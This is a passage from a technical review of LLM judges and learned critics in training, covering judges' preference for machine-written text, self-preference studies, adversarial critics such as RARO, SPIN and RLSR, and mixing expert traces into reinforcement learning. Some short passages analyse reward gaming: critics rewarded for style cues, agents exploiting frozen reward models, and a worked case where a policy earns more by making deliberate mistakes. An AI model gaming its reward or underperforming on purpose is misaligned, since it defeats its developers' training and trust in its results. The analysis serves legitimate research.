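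The 77% probably overstates how well people would do on the cases a conflict-aware pipeline sends them. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs with the clearest human preferences, while a pipeline selects cases where the models disagree, whether or not people find them clear. Human reviewers may do better with planted bugs in code, because they can often confirm a bug once somebody has pointed it out.

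The models disagreed with the researchers partly because they used a different standard. The instructions told both groups not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still gave this heavy weight. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. Training comparisons are also between answers to the same prompt, but there a critic is usually supposed to consider whether the prompt was answered.

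Readers also questioned the comparison with people. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the benchmark's authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that was too little time to form a considered opinion.

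Models do far better when an experiment can determine the answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems with measurable scores, and a separate coding model ran the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. Its choice of experiments could be checked against their results, whereas the labels in TASTE record only which proposals researchers preferred.

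## Stories and summaries: judges that mark down human writing

As with the Reddit summaries, when a judge ranks a person's story below a model's, the only way to check the ranking is to ask other readers. In several recent studies, those readers did not share the judge's preference. Developers use judges to decide which demonstrations to keep, so when a judge marks down human writing, they remove it from the SFT data before the policy can learn from it.

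A judge might choose machine text because it wrote that text itself, which researchers call self-preference. It might favor a style that language models have in common. Or the machine text might be better, in which case the judge is right. Switching to another developer's judge would fix self-preference but do little about a preference that all the models share.

### Short stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from other prompts on the same forum. They asked 115 people to rate stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without telling them who wrote each story. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories. The table gives average scores for five of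 the qualities.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the machine stories statistically significantly higher on two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and their ratings showed no significant difference on the other nine. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11, and on six of them it gave every machine story a perfect score.

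Counting significant results slightly exaggerates the contrast between the judge and the people. On creativity, the judge's scores for machine and human stories differed by 0.10 points and the people's by 0.11. The judge's gap was significant only because its scores hardly varied. But on nine of the 11 qualities, the judge's gap in favour of machine stories was larger than the people's, and on novelty it was 0.70 compared with 0.15.

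Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, which is misleading because Llama wrote none of the stories. It is a preference for machine style or machine quality. Translation could also have hidden differences in style from the human raters. About 91% of them were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was rating a machine's prose.

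Familiarity is one likely cause of the judge's preference. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's words are according to a model. The judge gave lower scores to text with higher perplexity on all 11 qualities, even originality and surprise. Text written by one model tends to be predictable to other models, so a judge that rewards predictable text will favour machine writing in general, including its own.

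### Summaries

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges with 1 to 12 billion parameters on summaries of 562 articles. About half the articles came from the CNN and Daily Mail collection that Stiennon and colleagues also used. To limit the effect of length, they kept only articles with a human summary of 95 to 105 words and told the models to write 100-word summaries. Each judge saw each pair of summaries in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same summary both times.

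The judges rarely chose the human summary. Eight of the nine chose the machine summary more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one, even if it came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

The link with overlap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because any preference, even a justified one, would fade as overlap rises. When two summaries are nearly identical, a judge has little to choose between, and its pick depends mostly on which one it reads first. Fang and colleagues also didn't have people rate the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated the CNN and Daily Mail references poorly, so many of the machine summaries may have been better.

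### Research papers

The evidence against the judge is stronger for research papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same keywords. A reviewing system built on DeepSeek-R1 scored the machine paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. Yet nobody had run the experiments in the machine papers, and a model had predicted the results they reported.

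Human annotators compared the papers in 15 of the pairs with the widest score gaps. They chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine paper 33.3%. The system was most likely to have overrated the machine paper in pairs with wide gaps, so people and the system probably disagree less on typical pairs.

Li and colleagues also tested style separately by having a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. Once the model had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain is close to the 0.28-point gap between machine and human papers in the main comparison, so style could account for most of that gap. Some of the gain may be deserved, since rephrasing can make a paper clearer.

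Human-written papers also scored lower the more negative words their abstracts used, and papers about bias, risks and attacks tend to use more of them. A filter that scored papers this way would remove topics from the training data as well as a style of writing.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several models have to judge one another's writing as well as their own to separate self-preference from a shared taste. Suppose judge A picks A's text over a human's 80% of the time and B's text 70% of the time, while judge B picks A's text 78% of the time and its own 68%. Both judges favor A's text by ten points, and on average the models pick their own text as often as each other's (74%), so the results show no self-preference, although judge A's alone would have suggested it. The judges may still prefer the models' text because it is better than the human's, and ruling that out requires human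 readers to compare the same texts.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, did both. Five models wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, then each chose between human and machine versions of the same item. People compared the versions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. For GPT-4's, the results were:

| Text | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-4's version |
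|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

People preferred the human product descriptions, so quality can't explain why the models preferred the machine versions. For abstracts and films, people preferred the machine versions too, so part of the models' preference was probably justified. The figures for people's preferences are rough because only 13 people took part.

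Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same choices to measure self-preference. The model for the share $y_{ij}$ of choices in which judge $j$ picks generator $i$'s text over the human's is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how attractive generator $i$'s text is to all judges, $b_j$ is how much judge $j$ likes machine text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is a model's extra preference for its own writing. Across the three kinds of text, the estimate of $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would have detected an extra preference of five points 97% of the time. The gap between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions was more than 50 points, so the models'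 shared taste was far larger than any self-preference. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the data come from Laurito and colleagues' public files.

### Is self-preference real at all?

Earlier reports of strong self-preference often had a simpler explanation. A judge that can't solve a problem is also bad at recognising the right answer, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's equally poor one. On questions about general helpfulness, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judge gave its own inferior answers an average of 39% of its vote. That was only 7 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers, and only this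 difference counts as self-preference. About half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined stayed statistically significant.

Strong models also tend to rate their own work highly because it is good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave other models' selections. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. No positive self-preference remained after controlling for quality and excluding two undiscriminating judges.

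Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. By Żatuchin's account, eight of their 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. This method works for comparing models, but it would be risky for comparing a model with a person. If the two scoring models share the bias towards machine style, a human answer has to be better than a machine answer to get the same score.

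A preference for related models may be more common. *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026), in which no judge scored its own output, estimates that judges favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Current models respond to authorship labels, though not consistently in their own favour. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon give four human-written texts marks out of 10, and changed only the filename. Compared with a rival's name, the judge's own name changed the average mark by −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. The changes were larger for some individual texts, with Claude's own name lowering its mark for one by 0.56 points and raising its mark for another by 0.75. Removing filenames and other signs of authorship before grading is therefore an easy precaution.

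### A setting without the bias

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found no preference for machine text in web search. They took 4,000 query-passage pairs, had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro grade how relevant each version was to its query. If anything, the rewritten passages got slightly more low grades. Relevance depends mainly on a passage's content, so style has less room to influence the grade. A judge asked a narrow question about content may therefore be safer than one asked to grade overall quality, though the experiment covered only one rewriter and one judge, both from the Gemini family.

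The same paper did find a large bias of a different kind. Balog and colleagues built an ideal ranking of search results from human relevance labels. On a standard scale from 0 to 1, this ranking scored 0.89 when humans judged relevance, and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.75. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the ideal ranking scored 0.86 and Flash's scored 0.95. Both rankings used the same original passages, so prose style can't explain why the judges disagreed. The two models probably make similar mistakes about what is relevant. A judge could likewise overrate demonstrations that a similar model had selected, even if people wrote all of them.

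### What a biased filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has one human and one machine answer to each of 1,000 prompts and keeps whichever the judge picks. The human answer is clearly better in 200 pairs, the machine answer is clearly better in 200, and the two are equally good in 600. The judge gets every clear case right but picks the machine answer in 80% of the equal pairs. The developer therefore keeps 200 + 120 = 320 human answers, but would keep about 500 with an unbiased judge.

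The average quality of the surviving answers is the same with either judge, because the bias affects only pairs of equal quality. A developer who checks only quality would not notice that more than a third of the human answers were missing.

A policy that fits the filtered data perfectly would write in a human style 32% of the time. Further rounds of rejection sampling with the same judge would lower that share. If the policy writes two equally good answers per prompt and a share $h$ of its answers are in a human style, the share after the next round is

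$$h' = h^2 + 2h(1-h)(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the judge picks the machine-style answer when the two differ. With $p$ at 0.8, the share falls from 32% to 19%, then 10%, then 4%. Tutone and colleagues warn of a feedback loop like this, but they did not train a model to measure it.

The measured biases can be larger than in this example. If the models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment had filtered the product descriptions, only 11% of those kept in the comparison with GPT-4 would have been human-written, compared with about 64% if people had filtered them. A cut-off score can have a similar effect. A filter that kept only stories with a perfect 5 for effectiveness would have kept all 100 of Tutone and colleagues' machine stories. The human stories averaged 4.61, so the filter would have dropped 39 of them if every imperfect score was a 4. People rated the two groups 3.32 and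 3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A judge that favours predictable text also tends to discard the examples that would change the policy most. The SFT loss is already low on text to which the policy assigns high probability, so training on that text changes the policy little. Some unpredictable examples are bad, but others demonstrate behaviour the policy doesn't yet produce.

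The best-known test of judge-based filtering, *AlpaGasus* (2023), had ChatGPT grade the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. A model trained on the roughly 9,000 examples with high grades outperformed one trained on the full set. This result supports filtering, but it can't show whether the judge is biased against human writing, because an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers. The filter also changed the mix of data by removing an unusually large share of the coding examples, and the new model gained no advantage at coding.

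### Correcting the judge

Matching the lengths of the two texts is worthwhile, but when Fang and colleagues did so, the preference for machine summaries remained. Showing each pair in both orders is also necessary, because order determined a median of 40% of choices in the runs where Żatuchin could check. Averaging over both orders pulls the result towards an even split, which can make a strong preference for machine text look weak.

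Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. This may not help human writing much, because Tutone and colleagues used a separate request for each quality and their judge still favoured the machine stories.

Rewriting both answers in the same style before the comparison targets the problem more directly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against independent judgements of quality, and according to Żatuchin, this kind of rewriting reduced self-preference by a third to a half. A developer could show the judge the rewritten versions but still train on the originals, since training on the rewritten versions would remove the human style that the correction was meant to protect.

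Adding judges can make a shared bias worse. If three judges each pick the machine answer in 80% of equal-quality pairs, and their choices are otherwise independent, the majority will pick it about 90% of the time. Judges from different developers would cancel out self-preference, but the reviewing systems that Li and colleagues built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 all favoured machine papers too.

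Human comparisons make it possible to estimate the bias and subtract it. People preferred GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, which in Bradley-Terry terms is a score difference of −0.58. The models preferred them 89% of the time, a difference of +2.09, so they scored the machine descriptions about 2.7 points too high. The same calculation gives 0.8 points for abstracts and 0.5 for films, so each kind of text needs its own human comparisons. A correction based on product descriptions would take about two points too many off machine-written film summaries.

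Those comparisons or ratings can also train a critic directly. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small reward models on human ratings of machine-written feedback. The reward models' scores correlated with new human ratings at 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a panel of model judges. The gain is modest, and it doesn't show whether such a critic would judge human writing more fairly.

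A developer with no human ratings can still rank the human and machine demonstrations separately and keep the same share of each. This prevents a judge's general preference for machine style from changing the mix, but if the machine answers are better, it also keeps human answers that should have been removed.

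## Critics trained to take the demonstrator's side

A developer who doesn't trust a general-purpose judge to score human demonstrations can train a critic to score them above the policy's outputs. The method needs no comparisons or ratings. It also settles disagreements in the demonstrator's favor in advance, because a low score for a demonstration counts as the critic's mistake.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

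Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is best, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000. This definition alone allows useless solutions, since a reward of zero for everything makes the demonstrations as good as any other output.

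A stricter version, which Zeng and colleagues describe, takes the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$ under a KL penalty and asks how probable that policy makes the demonstrations:

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big].$$

The direction of improvement is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[\nabla r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[\nabla r]\Big).$$

Each update therefore raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's current outputs. The two terms cancel once the reward model can no longer distinguish those outputs from the demonstrations. Suppose demonstrators give a short answer 70% of the time, the anchor gives one half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The best reward then scores short answers $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85 points, higher than long ones, and the policy gives short answers 70% of the time.

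SFT would have reached the same 70% directly. Training through a critic makes sense for models that reason before they answer, because most demonstrations contain an answer without the reasoning. An answer's total probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that can lead to it, and there are too many chains to compute this in practice. With a reward on the answer alone, the policy can find its own reasoning.

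### One round of RARO

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, turned this idea into a contest between a policy and a critic, which they call RARO. A single language model plays both roles. A round goes as follows:

1. The policy makes 16 attempts at each question, reasoning first and then giving an answer.
2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, but not the policy's reasoning. It reasons in turn, then picks one answer or declares a tie.
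3. The policy earns a reward for fooling the critic.
4. The critic earns a reward for finding the expert's answer. Half of its training pairs come from the current round and half from a store of all earlier rounds.
5. One reinforcement learning update trains the shared network on both roles, with a small KL penalty.

On mathematics, the rewards were:

| Critic's choice | Policy's reward | Critic's reward |
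|---|---|---|
| The policy's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| The expert's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that can identify the expert's answer with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p$ for choosing an answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it does best to choose only when $p$ is above 0.55. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the policy's reward would depend on chance.

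The prompt instructs the critic to identify the correct answer, or to compare two poems on their merits. But the critic gets a reward only if it chooses the one the expert wrote. If it chooses the policy's answer, it gets no reward, even when that answer is better.

### What RARO achieved

Cai and colleagues tested small Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, from which they used only the final answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt to fit each one. GPT-5 also compared the trained model's poems with the originals.

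| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion (wins against the expert's poem) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The strongest competing method without a verifier on DeepMath rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. This method reached 49.3% on DeepMath but only 2.2% on Countdown. RARO outperformed SFT on Countdown because its model learned to search, trying combinations, rejecting those that missed 24 and moving on to others. RARO's accuracy on Countdown rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7%.

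In both mathematical tasks, the expert's answer was almost always correct, so favoring the expert meant favoring the right answer. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown demonstrations, and Cai and colleagues discarded every problem it could not solve. DeepMath comes with established answers. The results therefore show that a learned critic can largely replace a verifier when the demonstrations are correct, but they do not establish what happens when the demonstrations contain errors.

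The poetry figure is harder to interpret. GPT-5 wrote each prompt to describe an existing human poem, which gave that poem an advantage in following the prompt. GPT-5 may also have recognised some of the poems. But all the models faced the same disadvantage, so RARO's lead over SFT is more informative than its 75% loss rate against the poets.

Accuracy fell when Cai and colleagues removed parts of the training method. Without the store of old answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. When the critic had to answer without reasoning, it declared a tie every time, and accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged one answer at a time instead of comparing two, and 38.6% without the tie option. Each training step also took 15% to 32% longer than with a verifier, and training on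 Countdown needed more steps.

### SPIN: the human answer always wins

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), introduced by Zeng and colleagues in 2024, has no separate critic. In each round, the current model writes an answer to each prompt. Training then applies the DPO loss with the current model as the reference, always treating the human answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected. The loss therefore pushes down the probability of the model's answer even when that answer is better. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrators', the updates cancel on average and further training has no net effect.

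One of Cai and colleagues' baselines works in nearly the same way. It started from the SFT model and ran three rounds of DPO, each time ranking the expert's answer above a fresh answer from the model. On Countdown, its accuracy fell from 40.4% after one round to 32.2% after three. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model reached at most 36.9%, below the SFT model's 42.3%. RARO's critic can output a tie when two answers are equally good, but the DPO loss treats every pair as a win for the expert.

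### RLSR: rewarding similarity

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, replaced the contest with a measurement. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, $E(y)$, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and each earns the cosine similarity between its own embedding and that of the human answer $y^*$:

$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}.$$

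The human demonstration always gets this critic's maximum score of 1, so the critic can never rank another answer above it. Unlike ROUGE, the critic also gives credit for paraphrases.

On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Qwen 7B had a length-controlled win rate of 26.34% after RLSR and 21.01% after SFT on the same data. But with the same data and embedding model, SFT did better than RLSR for Llama 8B (14.92% against 11.17%) and slightly better for Qwen 32B. SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT alone in all six combinations of model and dataset, and raised Qwen 7B's win rate to 30.73%.

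Similarity in meaning is also a poor guide to whether an answer follows explicit rules. On IFEval, which checks instructions such as a required format or length, Llama 8B scored 58.39% after SFT on one dataset and 20.62% after RLSR, barely above its 17.99% before training. An answer in the wrong format can have almost the same embedding as one in the right format. The smaller of the two embedding models processed only the first 512 tokens, so later text did not affect its reward.

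### One reward for demonstrations and comparisons

The methods so far learn nothing from annotators who compare answers. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, fit a single reward to both kinds of data. For single answers, the combined log-likelihood is

$$L(r) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

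The demonstration term comes from inverse reinforcement learning, and the comparison term is the standard Bradley-Terry one. The weight $\alpha$ reflects the relative size of the two datasets. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the usual pipeline, in which the reward model learns only from comparisons.

Li and colleagues argue that, in the joint version, demonstrations can correct a badly labelled comparison. Suppose two answers are equally good and demonstrators write each half the time, but the only comparison favours one of them. A reward model trained on that comparison alone would widen the gap between their rewards without limit. In the joint version, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1 and an anchor that gives both answers equal probability, the gap stops growing when the policy gives the favoured answer 75% of the time. In their experiments, the improvement over the usual pipeline was largest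 when good comparisons were scarce.

The same arithmetic applies when the two datasets genuinely contradict each other. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the anchor gives equally often. Demonstrators write A a share $d$ of the time, while annotators pick A in a share $p$ of comparisons. With $\beta$ at 1, setting the derivative of $L$ to zero gives

$$\pi_r(A) = \frac{\alpha d + p}{\alpha + 1},$$

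a weighted average of the two shares. If $d$ is 90% and $p$ is 20%, the policy gives A 55% of the time with equal weights. With four times as much weight on the demonstrations the figure is 76%, and with a quarter of the weight it is 34%. The likelihood contains nothing about which group is right, so the larger dataset gets the larger say.

The compromise also depends on $\beta$. The table compares the joint version, with equal weights, to the usual sequence, in which an SFT model that gives A 90% of the time is the anchor for a reward learned only from the comparisons.

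| $\beta$ | Share of A, demonstrations first and critic second | Share of A, one joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.1 | less than 0.001% | 87% |

Lowering $\beta$ makes the policy favor the annotators' choice in the usual sequence and the demonstrators' choice in the joint version. At 0.1, a reward gap of only 0.2 points is enough to make the policy write A almost nine times in ten. The comparisons push against this gap only weakly, because a gap that small changes their predicted outcome very little. A developer who switched to joint training and kept the old $\beta$ could therefore accidentally reverse the outcome of a conflict.

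This reversal occurs because Li and colleagues' derivation first divides the reward by $\beta$ in both terms, then drops the division from the comparison term. If the division stayed in both, the joint version would give 55% at any $\beta$.

### Critics that learn style instead of quality

A critic that is rewarded for identifying the expert's text can use any clue that distinguishes it from the policy's. If experts write "Therefore" and the policy writes "So", the critic can succeed without checking any steps. RARO's mathematical tasks offered few such clues because the critic received only final answers, such as "y = x".

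Poems offer many more clues, and training on them was less stable. The rewards of the policy and the critic swung back and forth, although the poems improved overall. In one published example, the critic compared two poems about death and the *Titanic*, called one "an abstractus timeframe-filled poem", and chose the other. Its stated reasons give little idea of what it was responding to. Still, style is part of what makes a poem good, so a critic that pushes a policy away from machine-sounding verse may be doing what the developer wants.

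The problem is more serious when the critic reads whole chains of reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a critic and changed its examples so that style would no longer give the right label:

- The good examples included the policy's own solutions, as long as they reached the same final answer as the expert.
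- The bad examples included the expert's solutions with errors added. For school mathematics, a program flipped plus and minus signs, altered numbers, or swapped the final answer with an earlier one. For medical and general science questions, ChatGPT wrote plausible reasoning that led to a wrong option.

Text in the policy's style could now be good, and text in the expert's style could be bad. Fanconi and colleagues added the changes one at a time for a 3-billion Qwen model on school mathematics:

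| Critic's training examples | Policy's accuracy | Chance that the reward ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| No matching of final answers | 31% | 62% |
| Policy solutions labelled by final answer | 56% | 77% |
| The same, plus all the corrupted expert solutions | 56% | 85% |

The corruptions made the reward better at judging solutions and cut its correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but they did not make the policy more accurate. The improved reward is still useful after training for choosing the best of several solutions, where the gain over a random choice was 18 percentage points with the corruptions and 8 without.

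Nearly all the policy's improvement came from matching its final answers to the expert's. Fanconi and colleagues call their method verifier-free, but a program that compares an answer with a known one is effectively a verifier. Reinforcement learning that checked the answer directly did better than their method in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Their method beat SFT in seven of the nine, counting the best of three versions each time. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.8% with the version whose critic judged only the end of each solution and 38.4% with the version whose critic judged every token, compared with 70.1% for SFT.

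Stories and advice have no final answer to match, so the more effective half of this remedy isn't available for them, but corruption is. A developer could have a model add a plot hole to a human-written story while keeping its prose, which would teach the critic that human style doesn't guarantee quality.

### When the policy becomes better than the expert

No policy in these experiments was clearly better than its experts, so answering the question takes a worked example. Suppose experts are right on 90% of problems, the policy's errors are independent of theirs, and RARO's critic can recognise a correct answer but has no other way to tell who wrote it. Then only pairs with exactly one correct answer help the critic judge which answer is the expert's.

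| Policy's accuracy | Only the expert is right | Only the policy is right | Chance that the correct answer is the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 6% | 86% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 32% |

While the policy is weaker than the demonstrator, the critic earns the most reward by choosing correct answers, even though some demonstrations are wrong. The policy can therefore learn to answer correctly on problems where the demonstrator made a mistake. With a tie reward of 0.55, the critic should switch to declaring ties once the policy reaches about 88% accuracy. Above about 92%, the critic earns the most by picking the wrong answer, because a wrong answer is now more likely to be the demonstrator's. The policy then earns more by making mistakes.

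RARO's store of old answers would delay this. If half of the critic's training pairs date from when the policy was right 60% of the time, and the critic can't tell old answers from new ones, the expert's answer is still the correct one in 72% of the informative pairs when the policy has reached 95% accuracy. The policy could then overtake the expert. This effect weakens as better answers fill the store.

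A developer could also stop training the critic while it still favours correct answers, before the policy catches up. But in the Atari experiments, new agents found ways to exploit frozen reward models. Using the critic only to select answers carries less risk, since the policy doesn't train against it. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a knockout tournament among 16 answers, judged by the critic, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

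The losses in SPIN and RLSR never favour a policy's answer over the demonstration. A model trained with them might still outperform a careless demonstrator by being more consistent, but the training does not reward it for finding a better approach. The automatic labels in the Atari experiments had the same drawback in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy. Joint training can reward a better approach if annotators see and prefer it, though the demonstrations still pull the policy towards the expert in proportion to their weight.

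## Expert reasoning traces mixed into reinforcement learning

Cai and colleagues trained a critic in RARO because they assumed that no verifier was available. For mathematics problems with known answers, developers often combine a verifier's verdicts with worked solutions from a stronger model. These pipelines use the verifier instead of a learned critic. The stronger model's solutions usually pass the verifier's check, so the conflict is over how to reach the answer. SFT trains the student to imitate the expert's wording, while reinforcement learning rewards any solution with a correct final answer, including one a tenth as long.

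*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied this conflict and proposed a method called CHORD. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already followed instructions and wrote an average of 659 tokens per mathematics problem. The expert, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, averaged 6,132 tokens per solution. The student had 5,000 expert solutions to imitate and 20,000 other problems for reinforcement learning. In a second test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools from 500 demonstrations and 5,000 prompts.

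Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares a student's attempts with one another. The student writes eight solutions to each problem, and the verifier scores them. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem. They left out the usual KL penalty, which discourages the student from moving far from its starting point.

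### Three phases of imitation

During SFT on the expert's solutions, the student's accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell for the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, then slipped again.

Performance falls at first because SFT trains the student to continue the expert's text, but at test time the student has to continue its own. Early in training, the student's text mixes the two styles, and no demonstration shows how to continue such a mixture. After one pass, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, had dropped from 11.7% to 8.5%, and the Llama student's tool-use score from 46.2% to 34.0%. The mathematics solutions averaged 9,966 tokens, much longer than the expert's, probably because the student had learned to recheck its work as the expert does, but not when to stop.

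With more passes, the student's text comes to resemble the expert's, so test conditions match training again and accuracy recovers. On AMC, an easier competition, the best SFT checkpoint reached 55.9%, up from 43.8% before training.

Finally, the student overfits the 5,000 solutions, so it generalises less well and its outputs become less varied. The loss of variety also harms later reinforcement learning. Suppose a student solves a problem 30% of the time. If its eight attempts are independent, they all earn the same reward only 6% of the time. If it writes nearly the same solution eight times, they almost always earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained a small model on wireless-engineering problems, found that reinforcement learning from the last SFT checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than from an earlier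 one, and attributed this to the same loss of variety.

Whether SFT helps later reinforcement learning therefore depends on when it stops, and the best stopping point differed between tasks. On mathematics, a long SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning clearly beat reinforcement learning alone, but a single pass of SFT beforehand lowered the final AIME 2024 score from 13.2% to 11.9%. On tool use, the long SFT stage lowered the final score from 77.1% to 76.1%. Only the tool call counts there, so the expert's long reasoning brings little benefit.

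### A single loss for both signals

CHORD trains on both signals at once and minimises

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\mu$ is between 0 and 1. The usual two-stage order is a special case, with $\mu$ at 1 during SFT and then switched to 0. The first version of the method, CHORD-μ, lowers it gradually instead, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps on mathematics.

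Gradually reducing the weight worked better than fixing it at 0.1 or 0.5, and a fixed weight of 0.02 was hardly better than reinforcement learning alone. With a constant weight, the student is pushed toward two different styles until the end of training.

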